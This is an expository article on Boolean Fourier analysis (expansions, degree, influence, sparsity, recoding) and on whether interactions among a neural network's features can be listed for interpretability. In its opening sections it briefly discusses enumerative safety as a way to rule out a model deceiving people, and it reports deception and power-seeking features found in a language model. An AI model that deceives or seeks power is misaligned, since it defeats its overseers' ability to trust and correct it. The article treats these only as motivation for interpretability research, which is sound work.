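# Boolean Fourier Analysis and Whether the Interactions in a Neural Network Can Be Listed

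## What does it mean to list the interactions in a function?

Boolean Fourier analysis, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies functions of on/off variables. It writes each function as a weighted sum of products, with one product for each subset of the variables. The weight on a product of two variables measures their joint effect beyond what each does alone, and the weight on a product of three does the same for a triple. Every function of on/off variables has exactly one such expansion, so in principle one can list all of its interactions. Computer scientists have used the method to study circuits, error-correcting codes, voting rules and machine learning. It is also relevant to the newer problem of explaining what happens inside a neural network.

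A language model processes text by computing long vectors of numbers, called activations. Single entries of these vectors, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on two small language models. This is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. By an automated score, the directions were easier to describe than neurons, clearly in early layers but barely in the last one. Researchers call such directions features, and here the word also covers any other variable we can switch on or off, including an input token or a component of the model.

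Dictionaries have since grown to millions of entries, as the title of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, giving his own views, notes that the AI company Anthropic built one with 34 million entries and speculated that orders of magnitude more features might remain to be found.

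The most ambitious use for such a dictionary is enumerative safety. Cunningham and colleagues define this as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not do something dangerous such as deceive people. They credit the idea to 2022 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay from the same line of research, Olah (2023) describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over" and calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

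A list of features would not be enough, though. Elhage and colleagues expected a model that represents the world to represent deception too, so finding a deception feature is little evidence that the model is deceptive. It would be more useful to show that such features take no part in certain computations. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code, and similarly suggests that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which those features participate. That requires studying combinations of features, which are far more numerous than the features themselves.

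A million features form about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 triples. A machine that tested a million combinations every second would finish the pairs in about six days and the triples in about 5,300 years. Checking them all is impractical, so listing the interactions is possible only if nearly all of them are negligible and there is some way to find the ones that are not.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem when they looked for the features behind a model's ability to finish sentences like "Alice gave a snack to". They ranked features on the working assumption that each one changes the output independently. This may be a fine approximation for that task, but checking it requires an exact definition of the interactions it leaves out.

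### The Fourier expansion

Suppose an experimenter picks n features, can switch each on or off in a given context, and reads a number off the output, say the model's score for a particular next word. (Real features have graded strengths, which this setup throws away.) The result is a function f of n bits, which one could store as a table with 2^n rows. Code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1. The Fourier expansion of f is

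f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x^S,

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the variables and x^S stands for the product of the variables in S. The empty product is 1. With two variables the available terms are therefore 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, and the size of S is the order of the interaction: a term of order 1 is a main effect, and a term of order 2 is a pair.

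O'Donnell (2021), the standard textbook on the subject, builds the expansion from the table of f. For each row a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 on that row and 0 on every other row. Multiplying each of these by the value of f on its row and adding the results gives f, and expanding the brackets turns this into a weighted sum of products of inputs. The expansion is unique because the 2^n possible products of inputs span the space of functions on n bits, which has dimension 2^n.

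There is also a shortcut to any single coefficient:

f̂(S) = E[f(x) · x^S],

where E is the average over inputs in which a fair coin decides each variable independently. To see why, multiply the whole expansion by x^S and average. Any variable that meets itself gives 1, so x^S times x^T collapses to the product of the variables that lie in just one of the two sets. Independent fair coins average such a product to zero, unless S and T are the same set and nothing remains to average. Only the coefficient of S survives. In the words of de Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, a coefficient is a measure of correlation between f and the corresponding product.

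The same cancellation, applied to f multiplied by itself, yields Parseval's identity:

Σ f̂(S)² = E[f(x)²].

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance of f, as Bun (2022) derives in *BLR Test, Influence*. Each of these squares is the share of the variance due to one interaction, and the shares do not overlap. The Fourier weight of a group of subsets is the sum of their squared coefficients.

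Parseval's identity gives some reason to hope for a short list. If f outputs only +1 or −1, the squares of its coefficients sum to 1, so at most 100 coefficients can be as large as 0.1 in absolute value, however many variables f has. But all the coefficients can be small. De Wolf notes that for a function chosen at random, the typical coefficient has size about 1/√(2^n). With 20 variables, that means roughly a million coefficients of around 0.001 each, and a list of them is no shorter than the original table.

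### AND, XOR and majority

Take the AND of two variables, with output 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Only one row of the table is nonzero, so the construction needs a single product, (1 + x₁)/2 times (1 + x₂)/2, which multiplies out to

AND = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4.

The variance of AND is 3/16. The two main effects and the pairwise interaction each contribute 1/16, so two thirds of the variance is at order 1 and one third is at order 2. A purely additive function therefore captures most of the variance, even though people tend to think of AND as a standard example of an interaction. The best additive approximation is (1 + x₁ + x₂)/4, which gives 3/4 where AND is 1, and 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4 where AND is 0, so it is off by 1/4 on every row.

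XOR is on when exactly one of two variables is on. With its output coded as ±1, it equals −x₁x₂, a single term of order 2, so neither variable has a main effect. An experimenter who switched x₁ on and off and averaged over x₂ would see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that x₁ does not matter.

The majority of three variables, again with output ±1, has the expansion

MAJ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

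Each of the four coefficients squares to 1/4, so the weight is 3/4 at order 1, 0 at order 2 and 1/4 at order 3. Order 2 has no weight because reversing all the votes reverses the outcome, and functions with that symmetry have no terms of even order. This complicates listing the interactions, because a triple can account for a quarter of the variance while all the pairs inside it account for none.

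Some authors, such as O'Donnell, code "on" as −1, which changes the signs of some of AND's coefficients but not their squares. Recoding the output from 0/1 to ±1 doubles every coefficient except the constant. Neither change affects the shares of variance.

### Degree and sensitivity

The degree of a function is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient: 2 for AND and XOR, 3 for the majority of three. Low degree is different from having few terms or few relevant variables, and changing a single output can destroy it. If a function of 20 variables has degree 2, changing its output from −1 to +1 on one of its roughly one million rows moves every coefficient by about two millionths. The coefficient on the full set is then no longer zero, so the degree jumps to 20, though the function has hardly changed. For approximate descriptions, the distribution of weight across subsets matters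 more than the degree. Measuring how the output responds to changes in the inputs helps to locate that weight.

The influence of a variable on a function with on/off output is the probability that flipping the variable, on a random input, changes the output. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, explains it through elections, where it is the chance that one voter decides the result. To connect it with the expansion, note that flipping variable i reverses the sign of every term containing xᵢ and leaves the rest alone. The difference between the two outputs is therefore twice the sum of the affected terms with xᵢ struck out, a formula that *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) uses as well. Square it, average, and apply Parseval's identity: the result is four times the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets that contain i. For ±1 outputs the squared difference is 4 when the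 flip matters and 0 when it does not, so the fours cancel and

influence of i = Σ f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain i.

When a 0/1 output flips, the squared difference is 1, so the flip probability is four times the sum of squares. For AND, as written above, the sum is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, and four times that is 1/2, the chance that the other variable is on. For real-valued outputs, the sum of squares itself is the definition.

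A function with ±1 outputs is monotone if switching a variable on never switches the output off. In such a function, each variable's influence equals its order-1 coefficient, so main effects are enough to identify which variables matter. XOR is not monotone, and both of its variables have main effects of zero even though their influence is 1, the maximum.

Total influence is the sum of all the influences. A set of size 3 counts once for each of its three members, so

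total influence = Σ |S| · f̂(S)².

For a ±1 output, where the squares sum to 1, this is the average order of the function's terms, weighted by their squares. It limits how much weight can sit at high order. Write I for the total influence; then, with both sums over the sets larger than k,

weight above degree k = Σ f̂(S)² ≤ Σ (|S|/k) · f̂(S)² ≤ I/k,

because |S|/k exceeds 1 for every set in the sum. A function with total influence 3 thus has at most 5% of its weight above order 60. That is a real restriction and a weak one, since a million features have about 10^278 subsets of size 60.

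Noise stability measures the effect of flipping many variables instead of one. Each variable is flipped independently with probability ε, and the noise stability is the average product of the old and new outputs. It equals Σ (1 − 2ε)^|S| · f̂(S)², so each additional order multiplies a term by another factor of 1 − 2ε, and noise shrinks high-order terms the most. For ±1 outputs, the probability that the two outputs agree is one half plus half the noise stability. The figures below follow from these formulas, with ±1 outputs and each variable flipped with probability 10%. Parity, the product of all its variables, is XOR extended to many inputs (up to a sign).

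| Function | Degree | Share of variance at order 1 | Total influence | Agreement after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 2 | 67% | 1 | 90.5% |
| XOR of two | 2 | 0% | 2 | 82% |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 86.4% |
| Majority of 101 | 101 | 64% | about 8 | about 80% |
| Parity of 101 | 101 | 0% | 101 | 50% |

The functions in the last two rows have the same degree but little else in common. The majority of 101 votes is mostly additive and tolerates noise fairly well. Parity has a single term, of the highest possible order, and 10% noise makes its output effectively random.

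### What an interaction list must state

An interaction list is a set of subsets with their coefficients, meant to approximately describe a function. If the coefficients are right, the mean squared error of the description is the weight of everything left off the list, by Parseval's identity. The explained variance, R², is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the function's variance. For AND with only its main effects listed, R² is two thirds. R² is meaningful only if the list's author states which variables the list uses, what input distribution it assumes, and how much error it allows.

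What counts as an interaction depends on the choice of variables. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A dictionary that is too large might instead learn the nine combinations. The same model's response to red triangles would then be a main effect, whereas in the six-feature description it is an interaction between two features. A dictionary can also lose information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. A list of interactions among the autoencoder's features cannot recover the information lost in the reconstruction.

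Coefficients computed under one distribution of inputs need not describe the function under another. Every formula above averages over independent fair coins, but features in a language model are mostly off, and some tend to occur together. Suppose two features always come on together. Then x₁x₂ equals 1 on every input that occurs, and AND can be written as (1 + x₁)/2, as (1 + x₂)/2, or as the original four-term expression. Whether AND includes a pair interaction then depends on which expression we choose.

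A list of interactions needs to specify how much error it allows and how that error is measured. For a function with ±1 outputs, de Wolf shows that the fraction of inputs on which the approximation has the wrong sign is at most the mean squared error. A list with a mean squared error of 0.05 therefore predicts the output correctly at least 95% of the time on inputs drawn from its stated distribution. This doesn't guarantee a correct prediction on any particular input, however, and the claims that Olah wants for safety, such as that a model will never lie, concern the worst case.

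## What makes a function simple: few variables, few terms or low order?

A function of a million features can have a manageable interaction list because it depends on only a few of them, because its Fourier expansion has only a few terms, or because each term involves only a few features. A variable is relevant if flipping it changes the output on at least one input, which happens exactly when the variable appears in a term with a nonzero coefficient. A function with at most k relevant variables is a k-junta. The number of terms with nonzero coefficients is the function's Fourier sparsity, and the number of variables in the largest such term is, as before, its degree.

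These numbers can differ greatly, as the following examples show. AND outputs 0 or 1, the average outputs a real number, and the others output ±1.

| Function | Relevant variables | Fourier sparsity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | 1 | n |
| AND of k bits | k | 2^k | k |
| Address function with m address bits | m + 2^m | 4^m | m + 1 |
| Majority of n bits, n odd | n | 2^(n−1) | n |
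| Average of n bits | n | n | 1 |

The address function works like a computer's memory. It has m address bits and 2^m data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number, pick out one data bit, and the output is the value of that bit. With a single address bit x and two data bits y and z, the function is

(1 + x)/2 · y + (1 − x)/2 · z = (y + z + xy − xz)/2.

*Fourier Sparsity and Dimension* (Sanyal, 2019) counts the terms for any number m of address bits by writing the function as a sum over the 2^m addresses. Each address contributes its data bit times a factor that is 1 when the address bits match that address and 0 otherwise. The factor expands into 2^m terms. Terms from different addresses contain different data bits, so none cancel and the function has 4^m terms. With 10 address bits, it has 1,034 variables and 1,048,576 terms, each with at most 11 variables.

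Parity has only one term, but that term involves every variable. AND on 20 bits has over a million terms, though we can describe it in a few words ("all 20 are on"). Most of these terms have very small coefficients. According to *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture* (2013), the absolute values of AND's coefficients add up to at most 3, however many bits it has.

A k-junta, a function that depends on at most k variables, always has degree at most k and at most 2^k terms, because its expansion involves only those variables. A low-degree function can still depend on many variables. The average of the inputs, for example, has degree 1 but depends on all of them. If the output is on/off, however, a low-degree function must have few variables and few terms.

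### Low degree with an on/off output

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1994 that a function with on/off output and degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) of its variables. A function of degree 3 therefore depends on at most 12 variables, even if it has a million.

Their proof, which Wellens (2019) outlines in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, compares the total influence with the influence of a single variable. If the output is coded as ±1, the total influence is the average order of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients, so it is at most d.

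Flipping a relevant variable xᵢ changes the output by twice g, where g is the sum of the terms that contain xᵢ, with xᵢ removed. This sum has degree at most d − 1, and it is not zero everywhere, because xᵢ is relevant. Let T be the set of variables in a term of g that has as many variables as any other. However we fix the variables outside T, the term on T keeps its coefficient, since only a larger term containing all of T could change it, and g has none. The restricted function is therefore nonzero for at least one of the at most 2^(d−1) settings of T. So g is nonzero on at least a 1/2^(d−1) fraction of inputs, and flipping xᵢ changes the output on all of those inputs.

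So each relevant variable has influence at least 1/2^(d−1). If the influences add up to at most d, at most d·2^(d−1) variables are relevant.

The bound has to grow exponentially with the degree. A decision tree is a procedure that reads one variable at a time and uses each answer to choose what to read next. If it reads d variables on every path, with a new variable at each branching point, it computes a function of degree d with 2^d − 1 relevant variables. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018) improves this example to 3·2^(d−1) − 2 variables. For degree 2, the improved function has four variables s, t, y and z, and outputs sy if s = t and sz otherwise. Four is also Nisan and Szegedy's bound for degree 2, so their bound is exact for that degree.

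Chiarelli and colleagues removed the factor d from the upper bound by showing that at most 6.614·2^d variables are relevant. They weighted each variable by 2^(−r), where r is the size of the largest term containing it, rather than by its influence. Every relevant variable has weight at least 2^(−d), so it is enough to show that the total weight stays below a constant.

They did this by increasing the degree one step at a time. A function of degree d has a set of at most d³ variables that includes at least one variable from every term of size d. These variables contribute at most d³/2^d to the total weight. Fixing their values in any way leaves a function of degree at most d − 1, and averaged over all the ways of fixing them, the total weight of the other variables is at least what it was before. The maximum total weight therefore grows by at most d³/2^d when the degree goes from d − 1 to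 d. These increments sum to 26 over all degrees, and using Nisan and Szegedy's argument for the low degrees lowers the constant to 6.614.

Wellens reduced the constant to 4.416 in 2019 and to 4.394 in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020), with a constant of 1.325 for monotone functions. In *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (2026), Valyuzhenich cites 4.394 as the latest figure for on/off inputs and proves a bound of 2.854·3^d for inputs with three possible values, such as a feature that is off, weak or strong.

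The newer bounds matter mostly at high degree. At degree 10, the original bound is 5,120 variables and Wellens's is about 4,500. The bound of Chiarelli and colleagues is about 6,800, which is weaker than the original. Their example has 1,534 variables, so the maximum lies between 1,534 and about 4,500.

### Why there are few terms

When a function's output is on/off, its Fourier coefficients must be whole multiples of a fixed step, a property called granularity. Hatami derives this in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. With inputs and output both coded as 0 and 1, the function is a polynomial with integer coefficients, and its degree is still d. Replacing each variable by (1 + xᵢ)/2 returns the inputs to ±1 and turns a product of at most d variables into a sum of terms divided by at most 2^d, so every Fourier coefficient is a whole multiple of 1/2^d. Recoding the output as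 ±1 doubles the coefficients and shifts the constant by 1, so they are all multiples of 2/2^d.

Every nonzero coefficient of a ±1 function of degree d has a square of at least 1/4^(d−1). The squares sum to 1, so there can be at most 4^(d−1) nonzero coefficients. The address function has degree m + 1 and exactly 4^m terms, so we cannot improve this bound. A ±1 function of degree 3 has at most 16 terms, however many features we define it on.

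Sparsity also implies granularity. If a ±1 function has s terms and s is more than 1, every nonzero coefficient is at least 2/s in absolute value. This follows from a result that *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* (2015) credits to Gopalan and colleagues. If an exact list for such a function has 100 interactions, each coefficient is therefore at least 0.02 in absolute value.

The terms also constrain one another. The square of a ±1 function is 1 on every input, so when we multiply the expansion by itself, everything except the constant must cancel. *On parity decision trees for Fourier-sparse Boolean functions* (Mande and Sanyal, 2020) uses the consequence that, for any two sets on the list, the sets in some other pair on the list differ from each other in exactly the same variables. A ±1 function therefore has either one term or at least four. In the majority of three, the sets {1}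 and {2} differ in variables 1 and 2, and so do {3} and {1, 2, 3}. The products of their coefficients are 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel.

### Fourier dimension

The terms are related, so the values of some can determine the rest. The Fourier dimension of a function is the smallest number of parities whose values determine the output on every input. The parity of n bits has dimension 1, though it has n relevant variables. The AND of k bits has dimension k.

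For a function with s terms, the dimension lies between log₂ s and s. Sanyal proved that if the output is on/off, the dimension is at most a constant times √s · log s. The address function has s = 4^m terms, and each of its 2^m data bits is a term by itself, so its dimension is at least 2^m = √s. Sanyal's bound is therefore nearly the best possible. According to *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions* (2020), it is unknown whether the logarithm is necessary.

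The proof starts from a lemma of Tsang and colleagues, which says that fixing the values of a number of parities proportional to √s can make the function constant. The nonconstant terms must then cancel, so each one coincides, up to sign, with at least one other. Which terms coincide depends only on which parities we fix, not on their values, so fixing the same parities to other values also leaves at most half as many distinct terms. Repeating the step eventually removes all the nonconstant terms, but the parities to fix next may depend on the earlier values. Sanyal's method takes the branch, or choice of earlier values, with the most remaining terms and fixes its parities on every branch. This adds the extra logarithm but yields one set of parities that works for every input.

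A function of low dimension can still involve many features, because a single parity can include all of them. Low dimension helps only if we treat parities as variables, which also affects interaction order.

### Why the bounds fail for logits

Neither bound applies to real-valued outputs such as logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next words. The average of a million ±1 features has degree 1 but depends on all of them. Flipping any one feature changes the output on every input, but only by two millionths. Nisan and Szegedy's proof relies on an on/off output changing only by a full step, so a variable that often changes the output must have substantial influence. In the average, each feature's influence is only 10^(−12). The bound on the number of terms fails because the coefficients of a real-valued function have no minimum size.

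Filmus (2019), in *Boolean function analysis*, notes that a function has degree at most d exactly when it is a weighted sum of d-juntas. The number of these juntas that can matter is limited when the output is on/off but not when it is real, so a logit with only main effects and pairwise interactions could have a nonzero coefficient on every pair of features. If researchers find that a second-order formula predicts a logit well, they still need to measure how many pairs they can drop.

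One could try to avoid this by studying a decision instead, such as whether one word scores higher than another. The output is then on/off, but its degree may be much higher than that of the score. For example, the average of n bits has degree 1, but when n is odd its sign is their majority, which has degree n, so the bound allows it to depend on every variable. The theorems also require the degree to be exactly d, and changing one row of a large table can break that. Approximate versions exist, including a theorem of Kindler and Safra that Filmus cites and others for functions with low total influence.

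### Short, readable and cheap to find

Fourier sparsity is the number of terms needed to list a function exactly. A function of only k variables (a k-junta) can have up to 2^k terms, which passes a million at k = 20. Low degree guarantees a short list only for functions with on/off outputs, and even then the limit for degree d is 4^(d−1) terms, which passes a million at d = 11.

Low order makes the individual entries readable. We can inspect a pair or a triple of features and ask why they would act together. An entry with 100 features is much harder to interpret, and knowing 99 of them tells us nothing about its sign, because flipping the last one reverses it. But low order does not make the whole list readable. The address function with 10 address bits has a million entries of order 11 or less, and "look up the bit at this address" is a far better explanation. For functions with on/off outputs,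 Hatami's notes show that the depth of the best decision tree is at most a fixed polynomial in the degree. Such a function, if its degree is low, can therefore always be computed by reading few variables on any given input, and that procedure may be easier to follow than the interaction list.

How much work it takes to find the list depends on what the experimenter can do. If the order is at most d, the number of candidate subsets falls from 2^n to roughly n^d/d!, but with a million features and order 3 that is still too many to test. If we already know which k variables are relevant, a table with 2^k rows is enough. Sparsity, meaning few terms, helps most when the experimenter can choose the inputs. *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing* (2019) notes that algorithms that use sparsity to compute the expansion of a function of n bits had existed for over twenty years. They can find a few large terms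 without testing every subset, even if those terms are of high order.

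## Does the order of an interaction depend on the variables chosen?

The parity of 20 bits is an interaction of order 20, but it would be a main effect if the parity itself were one of the variables. Anyone who studies a neural network has to choose the variables, so it matters which facts about an interaction list remain true under a different choice.

### Sums modulo 2

Suppose we replace each of n bits by a sum modulo 2 of some of them, in such a way that we can still work out the old bits from the new ones. With bits coded as ±1, a sum modulo 2 is a product, up to a sign. For three bits, let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁x₂ and y₃ = x₁x₂x₃. A ±1 variable times itself is 1, so x₂ = y₁y₂ and x₃ = y₂y₃, and the majority of three becomes

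MAJ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 = (y₁ + y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ − y₃)/2.

The four coefficients are the same as before, but they belong to different subsets. The degree has fallen from 3 to 2, and the share of variance at order 1 has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2.

The same thing happens for any function. Substituting the new variables turns each product of old variables into a product of new ones, since the squares cancel. The change is reversible, so different products stay different, and each coefficient keeps its value but may move to another subset. The change only reorders the rows of the function's table, so the new bits are still independent fair coin flips. Fourier sparsity and the R² of the best list with a given number of terms therefore stay the same.

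Degree and the number of relevant variables can change a great deal when we recode. If we continue the pattern to 20 bits, with yᵢ the product of the first i old bits, the parity of all 20 is just y₂₀, but the old bit x₇ becomes the pair y₆y₇. Recoding can also raise the order much more. If we replace x₁ by the product of all 20 bits and keep the others, the old bit x₁ becomes an interaction of order 20.

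The Fourier dimension from the previous section is the smallest number of relevant variables that any such change can achieve. *Sub-linear Upper Bounds on Fourier dimension of Boolean Functions* (2014) constructs the change by taking the parities that determine the output, adding others until the original variables can be recovered from the set, and rewriting the function in these new variables.

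Recoding the variables by reversible sums modulo 2 cannot lower a function's order below its F₂-degree. We can write any on/off function as a sum modulo 2 of ANDs, and its F₂-degree is the size of the largest AND in that sum. *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions* argues that these recodings leave the F₂-degree unchanged, because replacing each variable by a sum of variables cannot create a larger product, and neither can reversing the change. The F₂-degree is also never more than the ordinary degree, since reducing the integer coefficients of the 0/1 polynomial modulo 2 can only remove terms. The AND of k bits has F₂-degree k, so its order is at least k in every such coding. Majority of three has F₂-degree 2, so the recoding above is the best possible. Parity has F₂-degree 1, which is why its order can fall to 1.

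### The AND expansion

Even when we keep the same bits, we can expand a function in different products. The AND expansion, also called the Möbius transform, uses 0/1 variables bᵢ, so that the product over a set K is 1 only if every variable in K is on. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give the coefficient of K as

F(K) = Σ (−1)^(|K|−|M|) · f(M), over the subsets M of K,

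where f(M) is the output when exactly the variables in M are on. For a pair, this is the output with both on, minus the outputs with only one on, plus the output with neither. They applied it to a language model that scores film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a negative coefficient, but their pair has a large positive one. The coefficients add up to the model's score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops to −0.96.

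An AND coefficient compares outputs with everything outside K switched off, much as a geneticist might compare mutants with a reference genotype. A Fourier coefficient averages over all settings of the other variables. To convert between them, substitute bᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2 or xᵢ = 2bᵢ − 1 and expand:

f̂(S) = Σ F(K)/2^|K|, over the sets K that contain S,

F(K) = 2^|K| · Σ (−1)^(|S|−|K|) · f̂(S), over the sets S that contain K.

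Neither substitution creates a product of more variables than it started with, so the degree is the same in both expansions. The number of terms can be very different. The AND of k bits is one AND term but 2^k Fourier terms. More generally, according to *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2015), any function that is 1 exactly when k independent parities take stated values, and 0 otherwise, has 2^k Fourier terms. Parity is the reverse case. It is one Fourier term, but in the AND expansion it has 2^k − 1 terms plus a constant. With two bits,

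x₁x₂ = 1 − 2b₁ − 2b₂ + 4b₁b₂.

With 20 bits, the largest AND coefficient is over a million, but the output is always +1 or −1, so the other terms have to cancel it almost exactly.

### Why AND coefficients amplify noise

Suppose each measured output has an independent error of typical size σ. If we measure all 2^n rows, a Fourier coefficient is a signed average of 2^n outputs, so its error is about σ/√(2^n). The AND coefficient of a set of size k is a signed sum of 2^k outputs, so its error is about σ√(2^k). For a function of 20 bits with degree 2, the AND coefficient of a pair is four times the Fourier coefficient, but its error is about 2,000 times as large. Its relative error is about 500 times as large because the AND formula uses only four of the roughly one million rows.

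AND terms also overlap. Dropping Fourier terms causes a mean squared error equal to the sum of their squared coefficients, but products of 0/1 variables are never negative, so the errors from dropping AND terms can accumulate. For example, suppose a function of 20 bits is the sum of all 190 pairwise ANDs, each with a coefficient of 0.01. The squared coefficients sum to 0.019, but dropping all the terms causes a mean squared error of about 0.27.

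This matters for any method that looks for a few large coefficients, since the many small ones act as noise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the 2024 algorithm for finding large AND coefficients fails in practice because the AND expansion amplifies noise, so they use the Fourier expansion instead. Their example of an interaction is still "never fails", and the AND coefficients may well be easier for a person to read. One can always estimate the Fourier coefficients and convert them to AND coefficients, but the conversion amplifies the errors again.

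### Turning activations into bits

Activations are continuous, so an experimenter who wants on/off variables must pick two values for each. Suppose an output is the product of two activations. The pair interaction's share of the variance depends on the values chosen, even though the network performs the same multiplication each time. If "on" means 2 and "off" means 1, the share is about 5%. If "off" means 0 instead, the function is an AND and the share is one third. If the two values are 1 and −1, the interaction accounts for all the variance. *Learning to Understand* mentions several ways to define "off" for an input word, including masking it, omitting it, or averaging over what might have stood in its place.

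The order of an interaction depends just as much on the dictionary. As with Smith's coloured shapes, adding a dictionary entry for a combination turns a pairwise interaction into a main effect. We could give a purely additive description of any function by adding an entry for every interaction, but the whole description would be no shorter because the dictionary would then contain the interactions.

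### Bilinear layers

Some networks perform computations whose order we can read directly from their weights. Much of a language model's computation takes place in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers that process each token separately. In many current models, these layers multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, after passing one of them through a curved function. A bilinear layer leaves out the curve. Each of its hidden outputs is

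(w·x)(v·x) = Σ wᵢvⱼ · xᵢxⱼ, over all i and j,

which is exactly a weighted sum of pairs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained small language models with such layers. Their bilinear model needed about 6% more training data than one with the usual layers to reach the same loss, but it did equally well for the same training time.

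They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of these layers and examined one hand-picked output feature, which responds to negations such as "not" and makes positive words more likely. Its strongest interactions resemble an AND, in which a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature activate it together but neither has much effect alone. This is a pairwise interaction in terms of the layer's input features, but later layers receive the combined feature as an input, so for them it can be a main effect.

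Pearce and colleagues also found a way to remove the pairs. For any one output direction, the weights on the pairs form a symmetric matrix, and its eigenvectors supply new coordinates in which the output is a weighted sum of squares, with no products of different coordinates. A product of two activations, for instance, is

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4,

so it has no interaction if we measure the sum and the difference instead. The negation feature has nearly this form, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Each output direction has its own eigenvectors, however. A single rotation can remove the pairs from two outputs only if their matrices commute, which matrices in general do not.

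Order also grows with the number of layers between the variables and the output. Each bilinear layer multiplies pairs of its inputs, so two layers can produce products of four variables and three layers products of eight. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, note that L layers can express polynomials of degree up to 2^L if each layer also receives a constant input, which lets lower-order terms pass through. Attention, which moves information between tokens, has a bilinear version with degree 5, according to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026). Degrees multiply when layers are stacked, so one such attention layer followed by one bilinear layer can reach degree 10, and four of these blocks can reach degree 10,000.

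These are maximum degrees, and a trained network may use much lower ones. Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, then rewrote it in coordinates that make its weights as simple as possible. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant, which are main effects, made up about 90% of the size of the interaction weights. Most of the network's early computation was therefore linear, although it could have reached degree 8. The network was small and had 85% accuracy, and the result concerns the size of its weights, not the share of variance on real images.

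### A search for better coordinates

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for coordinates in which a network's interactions would be sparse. Their method rotates the activations at each layer so that the new directions line up with those that most affect the next layer, and discards directions that have no effect. They then graphed how strongly each direction influences each direction in the next layer. An edge represents one direction's influence on another, not a joint effect of two. But a direction with few incoming edges depends on few variables, so it is close to a junta.

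They compared this basis with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activations vary most. On small image classifiers, the new basis always needed fewer edges to preserve accuracy. It also isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles, and correcting that direction with the true label raised a model's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Results were mixed on networks trained on modular addition.

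The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT2-small, an 85-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. Removing 95% of the edges between two layers of 768 directions each would still leave about 29,000. Apart from a few directions that tracked a token's position, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The researchers suspect that the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

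In later work, they dropped this assumption and decomposed the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) split the weights of toy models into simple components, chosen so that as few as possible are needed on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach easier to scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

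The new version trains the components so that, on each input, removing any combination of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, has little effect on the output. An adversarial search picks the most damaging removals. If the training succeeds, the unneeded components have no sizeable interactions with one another while the needed ones stay on. The method also suffers less from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the order of its interactions should be more stable. Bushnaq and colleagues still found pairs that matter. In one attention layer, for example, two components together detect the word "it" followed by a form of a verb such as "is". Nobody has shown that the method works on a model close to the size of current ones.

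### Are some coordinates privileged?

One view is that an interaction's order depends only on how we describe the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) supports this by showing that, under mild conditions, we can match any algorithm to any network if we may recode the network's activations arbitrarily. In its experiments, algorithms matched even untrained networks with random weights almost perfectly. So finding some coordinates in which a network uses only main effects and pairwise interactions is no evidence about how it works.

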